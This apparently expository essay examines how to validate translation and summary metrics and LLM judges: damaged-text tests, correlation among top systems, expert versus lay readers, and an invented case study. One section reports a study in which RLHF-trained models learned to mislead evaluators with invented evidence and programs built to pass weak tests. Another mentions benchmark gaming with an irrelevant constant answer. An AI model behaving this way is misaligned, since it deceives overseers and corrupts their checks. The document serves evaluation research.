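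Nine of the 12 metrics had at least one blind spot. BLEU had none and passed every translation test, but its scores match human judgments less closely than the newer metrics' scores do, so passing doesn't prove that a metric is good. A blind spot matters most when the flaw it misses is more common in the system's output than in the human references. For example, a metric that doesn't penalize missing endings gives no advantage to a system that always finishes its sentences.

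LLM judges need similar tests. *BabelJudge* damages texts by cutting endings, shuffling sentences, altering numbers and removing names, using simple rules that work across all of its languages. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also includes changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases and new formatting. Both kinds of change are necessary, because a judge that marked down every altered text would pass any test that used only damaged texts.

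Haznitrama and Oh tested three recent models that judged translations against a checklist. When they reworded each question so that the correct answer was reversed, accuracy fell by 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 24 for GPT-5.4 and 58 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was left with 38.6%. DeepSeek and Gemini had each caught about 81% of planted translation errors, so testing only for planted errors would have made them look equally reliable.

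An extreme case of damaged output is an answer with no relevant content. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that giving the same irrelevant answer to every instruction could reach top-ranked win rates on benchmarks that use LLM judges.

### Agreement among the best systems

Developers usually defend a metric by showing that it correlates with human ratings. Much of that correlation can come from obvious failures, but a claim that a system outperformed people depends on comparing good outputs. *The illusion of a perfect metric* cites work from 2020 in which translation metrics correlated less with human judgments when only the top systems were compared. R-Precision for generated movement had the same weakness.

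To test for this, a developer can rank the systems by human ratings, remove them one at a time starting with the weakest, and recalculate the metric's agreement with people after each removal. The ranking should include human-written text. It's best to use one set of ratings to choose the top systems and another to measure agreement, because errors in a single set would affect both steps.

Some decline is inevitable. Suppose a metric reflects quality plus noise, and the noise is equally large for good and bad outputs. If its correlation with quality is r over all outputs, and the spread of quality among the best is u times the overall spread, then the correlation among the best is

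ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.25, this gives 0.32. The differences the metric has to detect are smaller than before, but the metric is no noisier.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) found a decline of this kind. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translated 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen, half from a philosophical treatise and half from a book of drug recipes. Specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had written it, and scored it out of 100.

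| | Treatise | Drug recipes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert score | 95.2 | 79.9 | – |
| Standard deviation of expert scores | 4.8 | 26.2 | – |
| COMET's correlation with experts | −0.07 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore's correlation with experts | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combined correlations look respectable because of the recipes, where all three models failed on two passages full of rare plant and mineral names. On the treatise, none of the seven metrics correlated significantly with the experts' judgments. The formula predicts a correlation of about 0.14 for COMET there, and 30 translations are too few to distinguish that from −0.07, so COMET may have been no noisier on the treatise than on the recipes.

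COMET could still be badly wrong about a particular translation. ChatGPT's version of one recipe passage had 13 critical errors and an expert score of 0. COMET gave it 73, while the treatise translations averaged 80.

Haznitrama and Oh ran a much larger test, using ten translation systems and 5,624 lines of film and television dialogue. They judged each translation by the share of items it satisfied on a checklist covering meaning, purpose and social tone. Across all ten systems, CometKiwi's scores had a correlation of 0.32 with the checklist results, and the best of the four metrics reached 0.53. Within each of the two strongest systems, the correlations were close to zero. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations, depending on the metric, 10% to 12% of those scored in the top quarter satisfied at most 60% of their checklist items, and 62% to 70% of those in the bottom quarter satisfied at least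 90%.

The main weakness here is that Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the checklists and graded the translations, including its own. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time, but they saw the translations without the originals. Some of the disagreement between the metrics and the checklists could therefore come from Gemini's errors.

The decline doesn't always occur. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes a metric that grades long reports by whether they answer a set of generated questions. Its rank correlation differed by only 0.01 between all 59 systems in a competition and the 12 that their teams had marked as top priority. Those 12 were probably strong, though the teams chose them without knowing the results.

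### Readers with and without training

Researchers often test a metric against human preferences, but different groups of people can have opposite preferences. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI prose with the work of 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs. Each excerpt was up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

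GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions as the MFA writers, which included 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers had to imitate. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing the source. The writers never judged their own work.

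The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so an AI win rate of p gives a ratio of [p / (1 − p)]². MFA readers' ratio of 0.16 for prompted AI on style, described as a six-fold preference for human text, corresponds to an AI win rate of 29%. The table gives the AI's win rates, with those for prompted models converted from the odds ratios.

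| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA readers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

MFA readers and general readers reached different verdicts on the quality of the prompted models' writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, although the MFA readers' preference on quality was modest, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 63%. General readers barely agreed with each other about quality (their kappa was about 0.1 in both conditions). Their majority preference is clear because there were so many of them, but it is a poor guide to what any one reader will like.

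Hiding the label doesn't fully hide the source if readers can recognize it from the prose. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA readers were much less likely to choose excerpts with high detection scores, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. The readers may have disliked the clichés as bad writing, or they may have recognized the excerpts as AI-written and marked them down for it.

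The comparison with the fine-tuned model was unequal because the model had the author's complete works, while the writers had 20 passages. It also used just 30 AI excerpts, each compared with three human ones, and the excerpts were too short to test whether the model or the writers could sustain a novel. The result is still good evidence that a model could beat trained writers at short imitations, even with trained readers as judges.

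The choice of readers also affects how good an automatic judge looks. *The illusion of a perfect metric* describes a comparison across 20 datasets in which language models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. A developer who validates an LLM judge against non-experts may therefore overestimate how closely it would agree with experts.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Taste matters less when an answer is either right or wrong, but people can still approve a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training used for the Reddit summaries, makes this mistake more likely.

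In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a reward model made for this task or a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program. The researchers rewarded it for passing the program's two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Ten students experienced in Python then had ten minutes to judge the program and could run their own tests.

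Each comparison used 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
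| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but only checking their answers against the known correct ones showed this. A blind comparison of answers from before and after training would have favoured the trained models, and a plot of approval against optimization would have risen as the developer hoped.

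The evaluators tried just as hard after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained models' output had become harder to check. Their answers contained more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong conclusions. Their programs were harder to read but could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, an incorrect program passed the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. An earlier version passed 58% of the full set, but its errors were easier to catch.

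The time limit explains part of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. People with more time would probably approve fewer wrong answers, but Wen and colleagues did not test that. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and are now old. When the researchers instead trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

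In a comparison with human references, raters' preferences are strongest as evidence when raters can see for themselves what matters, such as whether a paragraph is clear. To judge a dose, a translated contract or a program, raters need enough time and the means to check it, and some of the items should have known answers.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has built a system that summarizes town council meetings. The system's summaries average 74 on a learned, reference-free metric that runs from 0 to 100, and the clerks' summaries average 62. These numbers are invented. The system writes 16 summaries of each meeting and submits the one with the highest score. The company runs all eight checks, starting with the ones that take the least work.

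| Check | Result | Result that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged outputs | Wrong sums of money cost 1 point, and padding adds 3 | Every kind of damage costs many points, so the metric deserves more trust |
| Equal treatment | One random summary per meeting averages 67 | It averages 62, so the whole lead comes from selection |
| Matched length | The lead of a random summary falls from 5 points to 3 | It falls to 0, so length may explain all of it |
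| Held-out evaluator | The full system's lead is 0.2 standard deviations, down from 0.8 | It stays near 0.8, so the metric's own quirks are a less likely cause |
| New references | Summaries by experienced reporters average 69 | They average 62, so careless clerks are a less likely explanation |
| Blind comparison | The system wins 63% against clerks and 46% against reporters | It wins 63% against both, so it has beaten careful writers |
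| Preference and optimization | Readers prefer the best of 4 to a random summary 57% of the time, the best of 16 52% and the best of 64 45% | The share keeps rising, so heavier selection is worthwhile |
| Use | Residents answer 66% of questions correctly with the system's summaries, 58% with the clerks' and 68% with the reporters' | They do worst with the system's, so readers' preference was misleading |

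The first four checks, which the company ran without hiring anyone, show that 12 points is an exaggeration. Selection accounts for 7 of those points, and the metric overvalues length. But the system still scores slightly higher on the held-out evaluator, so it is worth paying people to find out more.

Comparing the system with the reporters shows that part of its remaining lead came from weak references. Its selected summaries score 5 points above the reporters' summaries, but its randomly chosen ones score 2 points below them. The blind comparison has 400 judgments against each group, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. That is enough to show that readers prefer the system to the clerks. Readers chose the system over the reporters 46% of the time, which is close enough to 50% that the two could be equally good.

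When the company chooses from more summaries, the metric's average rises from 71 for the best of 4 to 74 for the best of 16 and about 76 for the best of 64, but readers like the chosen summaries less at each step. The company should choose from 4 summaries, even though its published score will drop by 3 points.

The test with residents matters most because a wrong sum of money barely changes the metric's score, and readers in the blind comparison might not notice the error either. If residents had repeatedly got the council's spending wrong after reading the system's summaries, the company would have had to correct that before claiming any advantage. The results let the company say that its summaries inform residents better than the clerks' do, but not that they are better than the reporters'.
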